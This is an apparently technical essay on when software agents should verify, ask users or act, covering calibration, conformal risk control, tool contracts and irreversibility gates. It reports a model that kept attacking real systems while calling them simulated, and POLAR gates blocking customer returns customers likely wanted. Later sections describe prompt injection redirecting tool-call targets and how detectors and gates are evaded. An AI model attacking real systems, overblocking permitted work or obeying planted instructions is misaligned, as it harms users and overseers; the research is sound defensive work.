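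An agent choosing among several possible questions should rank them by their value of information, in units of utility. One method in Lin and colleagues' survey instead picks the question whose answer should most reduce the entropy of the user's intent, and asks it only if the reduction justifies the interruption. But entropy does not measure how much a wrong guess would matter. If the user is equally likely to want a report in either of two formats, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about the format and only 0.19 bits about the backup. Learning the truth about the backup is still worth 9.7 units of utility, while learning the format is worth almost nothing.

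### Checks that can be wrong

The original deletion example assumed a check that never errs. Suppose instead that the check always recognises a good backup but wrongly reports one 10% of the time when none exists. The agent then loses the folder in 0.3% of cases, which reduces the expected value by 3, so checking first is worth 9.7 − 3 − 1 = 5.7. If the false-report rate is f instead of 10%, checking is worth 8.7 − 30f, and the agent does better to leave the folder alone once f exceeds 29%. False alarms matter less. With f at 10%, a check that also rejected 10% of good backups would be worth 4.7 instead of 5.7.

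A pass raises the probability of a good backup from 0.97 to 0.997. The agent can now delete the folder or check again.

| Next step after one pass | Expected utility from here |
| --- | --- |
| Delete now | 6.9 |
| Make a second, independent check and delete if it passes | 8.7 |
| Repeat the check on the same stale copy, then delete | 5.9 |

The remaining 0.31% chance that the backup is missing means an expected loss of about 3.1. A second, independent check with the same error rate removes nine tenths of that loss and adds a loss of 1. If it passes too, the probability that the backup exists rises to 0.9997, and a third check would add more loss than it removes.

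Repeating the same check can be useless. Suppose the first check read an out-of-date copy of the backup catalogue. A second reading of that copy gives the same answer whether or not the backup still exists, so the agent loses 1 and learns nothing. The agent may also become overconfident. If it treats the two readings as independent, it will assign a probability of 0.9997 when the evidence supports only 0.997. In practice, two checks often share some causes of error but not all. A second check is worth making here only if it has at least about a one-in-three chance of catching a mistake that the first one missed.

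### Calibrate-Then-Act

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) examined whether a language model that is given the probabilities can weigh its uncertainty against the reward it loses by checking. They began with a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can look inside a box, which multiplies the eventual prize by a factor γ below one, or commit to a box and take whatever it holds. Their rule is to commit to the most probable box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to look inside it.

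This rule is optimal with two boxes, because one look shows where the prize is, and the prize is then worth γ. With three boxes, it can lead to too much checking. If the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% and γ is 0.6, committing at once earns 0.50 on average, while looking first earns at most 0.48. To decide exactly, the agent would need to compare the value of committing with the value of the best plan that starts with a look.

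Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, followed the rule in 94% of 100 puzzles when it saw the probabilities and reasoned before acting. It followed the rule in 20% when it saw them but did not reason first, and in 23% when it reasoned without seeing them. The 23% result is unsurprising because the rule depends on the probabilities.

In ordinary tasks nobody supplies the probabilities, so the team estimated them. For factual questions, they asked the model how confident it was and corrected the answer with a curve fitted to earlier questions, which maps each stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.618 to 0.029. The agent then saw the corrected figure and could either answer or run a search, which again multiplied its reward by γ. Searching pays when

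γ × P(correct after searching) ≥ P(correct without searching).

The team tested this on 1,000 questions, with γ drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.65.

| Agent | Searched | Correct | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never searches | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always searches | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Decides without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Decides after reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
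| Also sees its calibrated confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

A rule that used only the average accuracies with and without searching would score about 0.26, so it helps to know which questions the model can answer. But most of that benefit came from reasoning. The calibrated confidence added only 0.010, despite the large drop in calibration error. It did make the agent respond more strongly to the penalty for searching, with more searches when the penalty was low and fewer when it was high.

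The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning used a file-reading task. The agent had to write code to load a data file without knowing its separator, its quotation mark or how many header rows to skip. At each step, it could test for one of these properties or run its code and see the result, and every step reduced the reward. File names hinted at the format, and a separate small network turned each name into probabilities for the possible formats.

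Reinforcement learning alone raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259. When the agent also saw the probabilities during training and use, it reached 0.268. This is only 3.5% higher, but the two agents differed in when they ran tests. The agent with ordinary training always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, regardless of the penalties. The agent that saw the probabilities tested first more often when failed attempts were heavily penalized. Both agents had access to the same examples of names and formats during training, but ordinary training did not teach the agent to use them to decide when to test.

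Training on task success can also produce agents that check too little. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Leap* that agents trained this way explored only a narrow part of unfamiliar text environments and acted on assumptions carried over from training. They got better results by alternating ordinary tasks with sessions that rewarded the agent for discovering facts about its surroundings.

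Ding and colleagues' reward is unsuitable for dangerous actions because a wrong answer in their tasks earns zero, the same as no answer. If the software agent used that reward, and checking reduced the gain from 10 to 9, γ would be 0.9. The agent would then delete the folder without checking because 0.97 is above 0.9, although the true threshold is 0.999.

### When an action may already have happened

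An agent sometimes also needs to check after acting. Suppose its command to delete a folder returns a timeout error. The server may have deleted the folder but failed to reply. Repeating the command is harmless if the folder is gone, but if someone has since created a new folder with the same name, the second command will delete the new one.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts a layer of ordinary code between an agent and its tools. When a reply leaves the outcome unclear, the code waits, reads the current state and compares it with the intended result. It repeats the action only if the result is missing, and checks again if the state is inconclusive. Every attempt at the action uses the same identifying key, so a server that supports such keys can ignore duplicates.

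The study tested a Gemini Flash-Lite agent on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice, with 25 runs for each method and fault level. At the highest fault level, each action had a 35% chance of a timeout, and other faults could delay or split its effects. The layer cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% for customers and from 76% to 20% for invoices. The success rate rose from 64% to 100% for customers but only from 96% to 100% for invoices. Measuring only success would therefore have missed most of the problem with the invoices.

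The comparison is biased towards the new method because the ordinary agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. A separate test on the customer task, at a medium fault level, helps isolate the effect of each part.

| Response to an unclear result | Success | Duplicate actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
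| Check, retry if the result is missing | 72% | 28% |

The improvement comes from checking. Retrying may even have done harm, since each retry is another chance for a fault, but the gap between the last two rows is too small to tell. The check can also read stale data, as the software agent's can. A server may take time to show a completed change, so an agent that looks too soon will conclude that nothing happened and act again.

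### Separating an unclear request from a hard task

An agent may be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is incomplete, so it can't decide whether to ask the user from low confidence alone. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents report both their confidence in the chosen action and their uncertainty about the request at every step. Uncertainty about the request ranged from 0 if it had exactly one reading to 1 if critical details were missing, and the agent had to ask for clarification at 0.5 or above.

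One study tested five models on household tasks and online shopping, with about 100 tasks for each combination of model and method. Half the requests lacked a detail, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these, it received the full request. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68, 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence figure and 36% higher than for agents that also kept a record of their past confidence.

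These percentages overstate how well the method works. With half of the requests incomplete, an agent that asked every time would score 0.67. The method barely beat that on the household tasks and averaged only 0.46 on the shopping tasks. The models also made different kinds of mistakes on the household tasks. The last column compares success when using a single confidence figure to success when using the two numbers.

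| Model | Questions that were needed | Incomplete requests it asked about | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 48% | 36% → 46% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 59% | 93% | 54% → 23% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74% | 61% | 65% → 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 56% | 74% | 24% → 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 73% | 27% → 28% |

No single threshold suited every model. Raising it to 0.75 made DeepSeek-v3.2 much more accurate. It asked about 98% of incomplete requests, and 80% of its questions were needed. The same change made GPT-5.1 ask about only 4% of incomplete requests. A designer would have to tune the threshold for each model, and probably again after each update.

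Asking for the extra numbers may also have distracted the agents. Across all five sets of tasks, including three with complete requests, average success fell from 28.6% with a single confidence figure to 27.0% with both numbers. In runs where only the simpler method succeeded, Matsnev found agents that debated at length whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to the action. He suggests training models to make the distinction themselves, which might avoid this distraction.

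### The gain from stepping in

A person or program that supervises an agent also has to decide when to interrupt. A common approach is to estimate the risk of failure and step in when it passes a threshold. Lin and colleagues, drawing on other recent work, argue for estimating the intervention advantage, which is the gain in expected utility from stepping in now over letting the agent continue. For an intervention i after a history h of actions and observations, it is

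A(i, h) = E[utility | do i, h] − E[utility | continue, h].

If the utility does not already include the cost of intervening, the advantage has to exceed that cost.

Suppose the software agent is about to delete the folder without checking it. Continuing is worth −20.3 and making the imperfect check is worth 5.7, so requiring the check gains 26.0. Just after the deletion, the chance that the agent has destroyed the only copy is still 3%, but stopping it gains nothing. An alarm based only on risk would respond the same way before and after the deletion.

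A risk threshold is optimal in a simpler setting that the engineer C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, where a classifier must either answer or take a fixed penalty for abstaining. An agent's alternatives, however, change as it works. It can usually open the right file after opening a wrong one, but it cannot recall an email sent to the wrong person.

Similarly, an agent should hand a decision to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus any loss from asking. Even a very uncertain agent should therefore keep the decision if the expert knows no more than it does. An agent that waits to ask may learn whether it needs help, but it may also take an irreversible step in the meantime, and a warning is useful only before that step.

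The advantage of intervening is harder to estimate than the risk, because each run shows the outcome with the intervention or without it, but not both. Replaying a run from the same point, as investigators did after the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, can show the other outcome if the tools are simulated.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers cannot calculate utilities for every action, so they write general guidance. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

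*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that the model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise". The rule applies even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, so it rules out the reasoning of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which kept attacking real systems while describing them as simulated. Under this rule, the model must act on the more harmful possibility, that the effects are real, however improbable it thinks that is.

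OpenAI also changed its general principle on controlling and reporting side effects so that users can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but it may make little practical difference because users could already authorise many side effects.

OpenAI tries to limit both harmful guesses and needless questions when a request is unclear. In an earlier edition of the Model Spec (2025), it told the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Under the revised rules, as Mowshowitz describes them, the model should also check with the user before doing something they might regret, such as sending an angry email. It can warn the user and suggest something safer, but the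 user decides.

Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character and virtue, with OpenAI's document, which consists of principles and rules of action. A specific rule is easier to test because an evaluator can construct a case and see whether the model follows the rule. Good character might guide a model on irreversible actions that no rule anticipated, but an evaluator can judge character only from many decisions.

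Neither kind of document guarantees the behaviour it describes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Too many questions, and approvals nobody reads

Every question interrupts someone, so an agent should ask more readily when a wrong guess would do more harm. Suppose an interruption does 1 unit of harm. If deleting the wrong folder does 1,000 units, the agent should ask whenever its chance of picking the wrong one exceeds 0.1%. If buying a shirt in the wrong colour does 5 units, it should ask only when its chance of error exceeds 20%. Matsnev's fixed threshold is the same for both requests, so it would let the agent guess between folders whenever the request seemed only slightly unclear.

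Asking for permission has a different weakness, because the user may approve without reading. An approval is a check with its own error rate, so the earlier formula applies. If asking reduces the payoff by 1 and the user approves everything, asking and then deleting is worth −21.3, slightly worse than deleting without asking. Asking is better than leaving the folder alone only if the user catches at least 71% of missing backups.

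Frequent requests could make it hard for the user to keep paying that much attention. If the agent asks about every folder, the user should approve 97 of every 100 requests, and so has little reason to examine the next one. If the agent first runs the imperfect check and asks only when it finds no backup, it asks about fewer than 3 folders in 100. The user then sees the cases where their knowledge is most likely to matter, but the agent still needs a second check for the folders that pass the first.

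The wording of a request affects whether the user's approval adds any evidence. Suppose an agent has seen a log entry saying that a folder was backed up, but has not opened the backup. If the agent writes "This folder is backed up. Delete it?", a user who trusts that statement is relying on the same log entry, which may be out of date, so the approval adds no independent evidence. If the agent writes that it has seen only the log entry and has not opened the backup, the user knows what remains to be checked.

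## Limits on the risk of tool calls

Users want an agent to ask few questions, and developers want some guarantee about the mistakes it makes when it doesn't ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) offered an early guarantee of this kind with KnowNo, a method that applies conformal prediction to the choices of a language model that plans for a robot.

### KnowNo and the robot that asks

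Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and each option's score is the probability the model gives its letter. Options that score above a threshold form the prediction set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

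Ren and colleagues labelled the correct option in 400 scenarios and set the threshold with the conformal quantile rule. The set then contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − ε. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot also succeeds in at least that share of new scenarios. For tasks with several steps, they gave each recorded run one score, the lowest probability the model assigned to a correct option at any step. A single threshold then covers the whole run.

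The table gives the results on two real robots. The uncalibrated method adds options until their combined probability reaches a threshold, which the team tuned so that the method's planning success in simulation matched KnowNo's.

| Task and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, uncalibrated sets | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
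| Sorting food, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, uncalibrated sets | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for choosing a plan but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the person answers faithfully. Much of the success also came from the person's help, which the robot requested at least once in 92% of the sorting runs. With GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, the method still met its planning target by asking for help in 86% of cases. The guarantee can therefore hold even with a poor model if the robot asks for help more often.

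Later work aimed for fewer and better questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model explain its reasoning before calibration, and gives examples in which KnowNo asked needlessly or acted when it should have asked. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the guarantee to teams of robots, but the guarantee still requires calibration scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the new scenarios.

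*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the model to produce smaller sets. If the correct option scores above the threshold, training penalises any wrong option that does too. For example, if the threshold is 0.2, the correct option scores 0.6 and a wrong option scores 0.3, the penalty is proportional to the 0.1 by which the wrong option exceeds the threshold. If the correct option scores below the threshold, training concentrates on raising its score. The designer recalibrates after training, so the guarantee still holds. With smaller sets, the robot asks for help less often.

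The software agent needs a failure limit of about 0.1%, far below KnowNo's 15% to 25%. Calibrating for that limit takes at least 999 labelled scenarios, or about ten hours of work at the speed Ren and colleagues report. That much labelling is feasible, but with such a low limit the prediction set would probably contain several options almost every time, so the agent would ask about nearly everything.

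### An average that hides the dangerous argument

KnowNo picks from five complete actions, whereas a software agent writes its own tool calls, each with several arguments. Developers can limit the resulting errors with conformal risk control, which replaces "the set missed the truth" with any loss between 0 and 1 that can only grow as a gate becomes more permissive. If Lᵢ(λ) is the loss in recorded case i at threshold λ, the designer chooses the most permissive λ that satisfies

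(1 + sum of Lᵢ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding 1 accounts for the worst possible outcome on the next case. With 999 cases and a 1% limit, the gate may let through at most nine failures. The rule cannot achieve a limit below 1/(n + 1), even if the gate lets through no failures. *CORA* (2026) uses this rule to limit the rate at which phone-operating agents carry out harmful actions, and it meets its target on held-out tests.

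A single limit on the overall error rate doesn't control which mistakes the agent makes. Suppose an agent's calls contain 10,000 arguments, of which 200 (2%) name a recipient. An overall limit of 5% allows 500 wrong arguments, so the agent could get every recipient wrong and still stay within the limit. The overall limit would have to be 0.02% to guarantee that at most 1% of recipients are wrong, and the gate would then block many harmless calls.

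*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case on InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in the text an agent reads. With a 10% overall limit, only 2.9% of all arguments were violations, yet every attacked argument that specified a recipient or other target got through.

### A separate limit for each role

Rahman and colleagues propose giving each kind of tool-call argument its own threshold and limit, a method they call role-stratified conformal risk control. The roles include targets (such as recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and content. An incoming email may reasonably influence the body of a reply, but it should not decide where a payment goes. An argument counts as a violation if untrusted text changes it against the user's intent and the gate lets it through.

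A detector scores each argument of a tool call by its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. If the score is above the threshold for that argument's role, the system restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise withholds the argument or asks a person.

The main tests replayed recorded runs of six models that are now old. The runs were on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The competing defences were simplified versions of published systems.

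| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed rule, blocks whole calls | 1.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| Fixed threshold for arguments | 2.1% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal, one overall limit | 6.0% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Conformal, one limit per role | 0% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The last method stopped every attack but interfered with nearly a third of harmless arguments. When it had to reject flagged calls because it could not restore trusted values, it completed only 9.9% of tasks. This is largely because the detector is weak, with an AUROC for targets of only 0.71, so a threshold strict enough to meet the limit also flags many harmless values. For low-stakes calls, a developer might reasonably prefer the fixed threshold.

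Setting a separate threshold for each role also improved robustness more than conformal calibration did. Rahman and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed and tested eight new combinations of models and attacks. Methods with a threshold for each role met a 2% limit every time, with or without conformal calibration, while a conformal method with one overall threshold met it 57.5% of the time. When they recalibrated on the new conditions, conformal calibration raised compliance from 89.4% to 97.5%.

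Rare roles still have too few calibration examples to support a low limit. The calibration sets held between 0 and 22 credentials, and even for the model with the most, the lowest limit they could support averaged about 6.7%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with targets and commands. The pool can meet a 1% limit, but it brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because correct targets can offset errors among credentials in the pooled error rate.

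An agent that is easily fooled can also meet the limit when attacks are rare, because the limit's denominator includes arguments that nobody attacked. Attackers went after 85% to 94% of targets in these tests, but if real attackers go after only 1% of recipients, an agent that falls for every attack still meets a 1% limit. Calibrating only on attacked arguments avoids this problem, because the resulting limit does not depend on how common attacks are.

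Even a perfect version of this check would cover only the values of a tool call's arguments. It could stop a planted instruction from changing which folder the agent deletes, but it would not show whether that folder has a backup.

### Harm that builds up over several calls

Some harms can't be detected by checking each tool call on its own. An agent might read a private certificate, copy a field from it into a note, and later email the note to an outsider. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a risk budget for the whole episode. It keeps a ledger of harms defined in advance, such as leaks and unauthorised payments, and assigns the episode a loss of 1 if any of them occurs before the agent stops.

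A gate scores each proposed call and stops the agent at the first one above a threshold. Raising the threshold never ends an episode earlier, so it never lowers the loss. The designer can therefore apply conformal risk control, treating each whole episode as one case. G-CARB also selects the records used in the score. It traces shared identifiers and copied text from private sources to the proposed call and excludes unrelated records.

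As with the robot's ten steps, one conformal bound on the whole episode needs far less data than a separate bound for each call. Splitting a 1% limit equally over 20 calls gives each call 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, so each bound needs at least 1,999 calibration cases. A single bound on the episode needs 99 calibration episodes, although with only 99 the gate must be strict enough to have prevented every recorded harm. If each call had its own 1% limit instead, the risk over 20 calls could reach 20%.

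An agent can stay under a limit on the rate of harmful steps without reducing the share of episodes in which harm occurs. In one of Yu and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, a gate calibrated on the rate of harmful steps kept that rate at 2.7%, under a 5% limit. Harm still occurred in 13.3% of episodes, the same share as with no gate.

With the same model and limit, G-CARB cut the share of harmful episodes to 3.5% and completed 10 percentage points more tasks than a gate that scored the full history. But a gate that scored an equally large random selection of earlier records did just as well. The scoring rule adds points for any private record in its input, related or not, so omitting records reduces false alarms regardless of which ones are omitted. Tracing the connections helped in artificial tests built around them. In one set, G-CARB stopped no harmless episodes, while scoring the full history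 stopped a third of them and scoring a random selection stopped two thirds.

The agent completed far fewer tasks under the budget either way. The gate with random records stopped about half the episodes, and the agent completed 17% of tasks, compared with 44% without a gate. With another model, the gate had to stop 99% of episodes to meet a 5% limit. The guarantee also covers only the harms in the ledger. Nobody has audited the ledger independently, and its matching rules can miss a private fact that the agent paraphrases.

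*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) also calibrates whole runs, but counts a wrong tool result as a failure even when the final answer looks right. Suppose 1% of runs produce an accepted answer that is visibly wrong, and another 6% produce one that looks right but rests on a wrong tool result. Checking only final answers would give a failure rate of 1% instead of 7%.

### A contract for a tool

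A perception contract lists the readings a sensor may give in each true state, and engineers can write the same kind of list for a tool. Suppose the software agent has a program that compares every file in the folder with its backup copy. The contract applies provided that the program reads the files themselves rather than a stored catalogue, it covers all of them, and nobody changes the folder or the copy before the deletion finishes.

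| True situation | Results the contract permits |
| --- | --- |
| A complete, readable copy exists | "All match", "difference found" or "could not finish" |
| No complete, readable copy exists | "Difference found" or "could not finish" |
| One of the conditions fails | Any result |

The agent deletes the folder only if the conditions hold and the check returns "all match". If no good copy exists, the contract rules out that result, so the agent cannot destroy the only copy. The contract permits false alarms because they do no damage. The agent can safely leave the folder alone or run another read-only check after any permitted result.

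The contract for the log is much weaker. A log can show a completed backup even when no good copy exists, so no log entry makes deletion safe under a contract, even if it raises the probability that a good copy exists to 0.97. A comparison that stops after the first thousand files breaks its contract, however convincing its report is.

Engineers have an advantage over people who test cameras because they can damage copies on purpose. If 3,000 damaged copies produce no false "all match", they can be 95% confident that the false-match rate is below 0.1% for the kinds of damage they tried. They may also be able to prove that simple comparison code meets its contract. But a search engine or another language model can return almost any text in any situation. An accurate contract for such a tool rules out nothing, so its results alone can never justify a dangerous action.

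Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system of tool contracts called ToolGate, which is unrelated to the image-reading study of the same name. It gives each tool a precondition, which must hold before the agent can call it, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy before the agent can add it to a store of trusted facts. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 45% of repository-management tasks, compared with 39% for the best rival. However, its postconditions test only the format, type and consistency of a result, so a well-formed log entry about the wrong folder could pass. A perception contract also needs a tested link between the result and the world.

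Writing contracts by hand for hundreds of tools would be slow. *Contract2Tool* (2026) has a model predict each tool's requirements, effects and level of risk. For example, the model might predict that a calendar update needs an event identifier and is high-risk because it changes outside data. Those predictions can be wrong too, so a person should check the ones that permit irreversible actions.

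### Blocking calls that cannot be undone

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of estimating how likely a call is to go wrong. Before making a call that changes data, POLAR looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the change. Experts specify in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed, with a weight w between 0 and 1 for their confidence.

| What the experts recorded | Score |
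| --- | --- |
| Another call reverses the effect | w |
| The effect is reversible while a stated condition holds | w, or 0 if the condition fails |
| Another call compensates for part of the effect | w × (1 − share lost) |
| The call uses up something permanently | 0 |
| The call has an effect outside the system | 0 |

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if POLAR finds no complete sequence. It would probably allow the software agent to move the folder to an archive, and block a permanent deletion with no recorded way to undo it.

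Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three domains of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The average task reward rose with POLAR in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline domain, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the strongest model's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.54. In retail, GPT-OSS-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model 150 times from returning delivered items and 103 times from exchanging them, though customers may well have wanted those returns and exchanges.

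These results do not show that POLAR prevents harm, because nobody labelled which blocked calls were harmful. They also do not show that the search for an undo sequence is useful. Kang and colleagues tried a version that recognised only exact reversals. The airline rules contain no exact reversals, so this version blocked almost every change. It gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080 in a comparable run. The benefit may have come simply from stopping weak agents from making changes.

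POLAR uses its rules and its record of the current state to check that a recovery path exists, but it never runs the undo sequence to test it. If the experts mark deletion as reversible whenever a backup exists, and the state record is copied from the backup log without verifying it, POLAR will approve the deletion on the same doubtful evidence as the agent. A call can also be reversible even though the user never authorised it.

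### Which robotics assumptions hold for tool calls

| Assumption | Chance constraints | Conformal prediction | Perception contracts | Tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known error distribution | Needed, or at least its mean and variance | Not needed | Not needed | Rarely holds |
| Exchangeable cases | Not needed | Needed | Needed when testing by sampling | Holds until tools, models or attacks change |
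| Conditions that can be listed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Holds for narrow tools, not for open text |
| Defined failure | Needed | Needed | Needed | Holds for a wrong recipient, less so for a misleading email |
| Available fallback | Needed | Needed | Needed | Usually holds before the first irreversible step |

Software agents often have an easier fallback than robots, because they can usually decline to act. They lose that option partway through some tasks, such as after cancelling a flight but before booking its replacement.

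Planted content is the most serious threat to the statistical guarantees because an attacker, unlike sensor noise, looks for gaps in the calibration set. If one attempt in 100 gets past a gate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lin and colleagues note that planted text can also change both an agent's action and its stated confidence, so a gate that relies on stated confidence may allow an action it should block. Hu and Su (2026) found in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that planted content cut coverage on the same questions from 90% to 74%, and cut it further where models were unsure.

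Recalibrating on new attacks can restore a limit on risk, but sometimes it disrupts too much harmless activity to be practical. When Rahman and colleagues removed the attacker's exact wording from their detector's input, its AUROC for targets fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than chance. A single threshold set beforehand then let through 4.8% of violations on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating separately for each role reduced the rate to 0.04%, but the gate interfered with 84% of harmless arguments. A contract is more reliable if it allows for any content in text an attacker can write, and bases permission only on results the attacker can't alter.

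A more ordinary problem is that a new version of a search engine, backup program or language model can suddenly make old records unrepresentative. Rahman and colleagues' frozen role thresholds stayed within a 2% limit in all 24 tests with unfamiliar sets of tools, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that they will with other tools. In general, if the total variation distance between the old and new cases (the largest difference in any event's probability) is 0.1, a 2% limit on the old cases guarantees only a 12% limit on the new ones.

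Opoku and Banahene give more weight to old runs that resemble the current one, which helps only if there are enough such runs. If 50 of 1,000 recorded runs resemble the current one and share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 50, which is too small to support a 1% limit. Their guarantee also requires a bound on the difference between the old runs and the current one that remains after weighting.

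The gate can cause a similar shift. Yu and colleagues calibrate on runs recorded without a gate, and prove that replaying them gives the right answer if the gate doesn't affect the agent before stopping it. If the gate warns the agent or lets it try again, the agent may behave differently, and the designer has to collect new runs.

Even when nothing changes, calibration can require too many recorded runs to be practical for rare disasters. Suppose the worst thing an agent could do, such as erasing a company's only customer database, causes a loss of 1,000,000 units, and the company will accept an expected loss of at most 10 units per run. Conformal risk control needs losses scaled to between 0 and 1, so the limit becomes 10/1,000,000, and certifying it takes at least 99,999 recorded runs. The tools would probably change long before anyone collected that many. A rule that denies the agent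 permission to erase the database doesn't require these records, but someone has to anticipate the disaster to write the rule.
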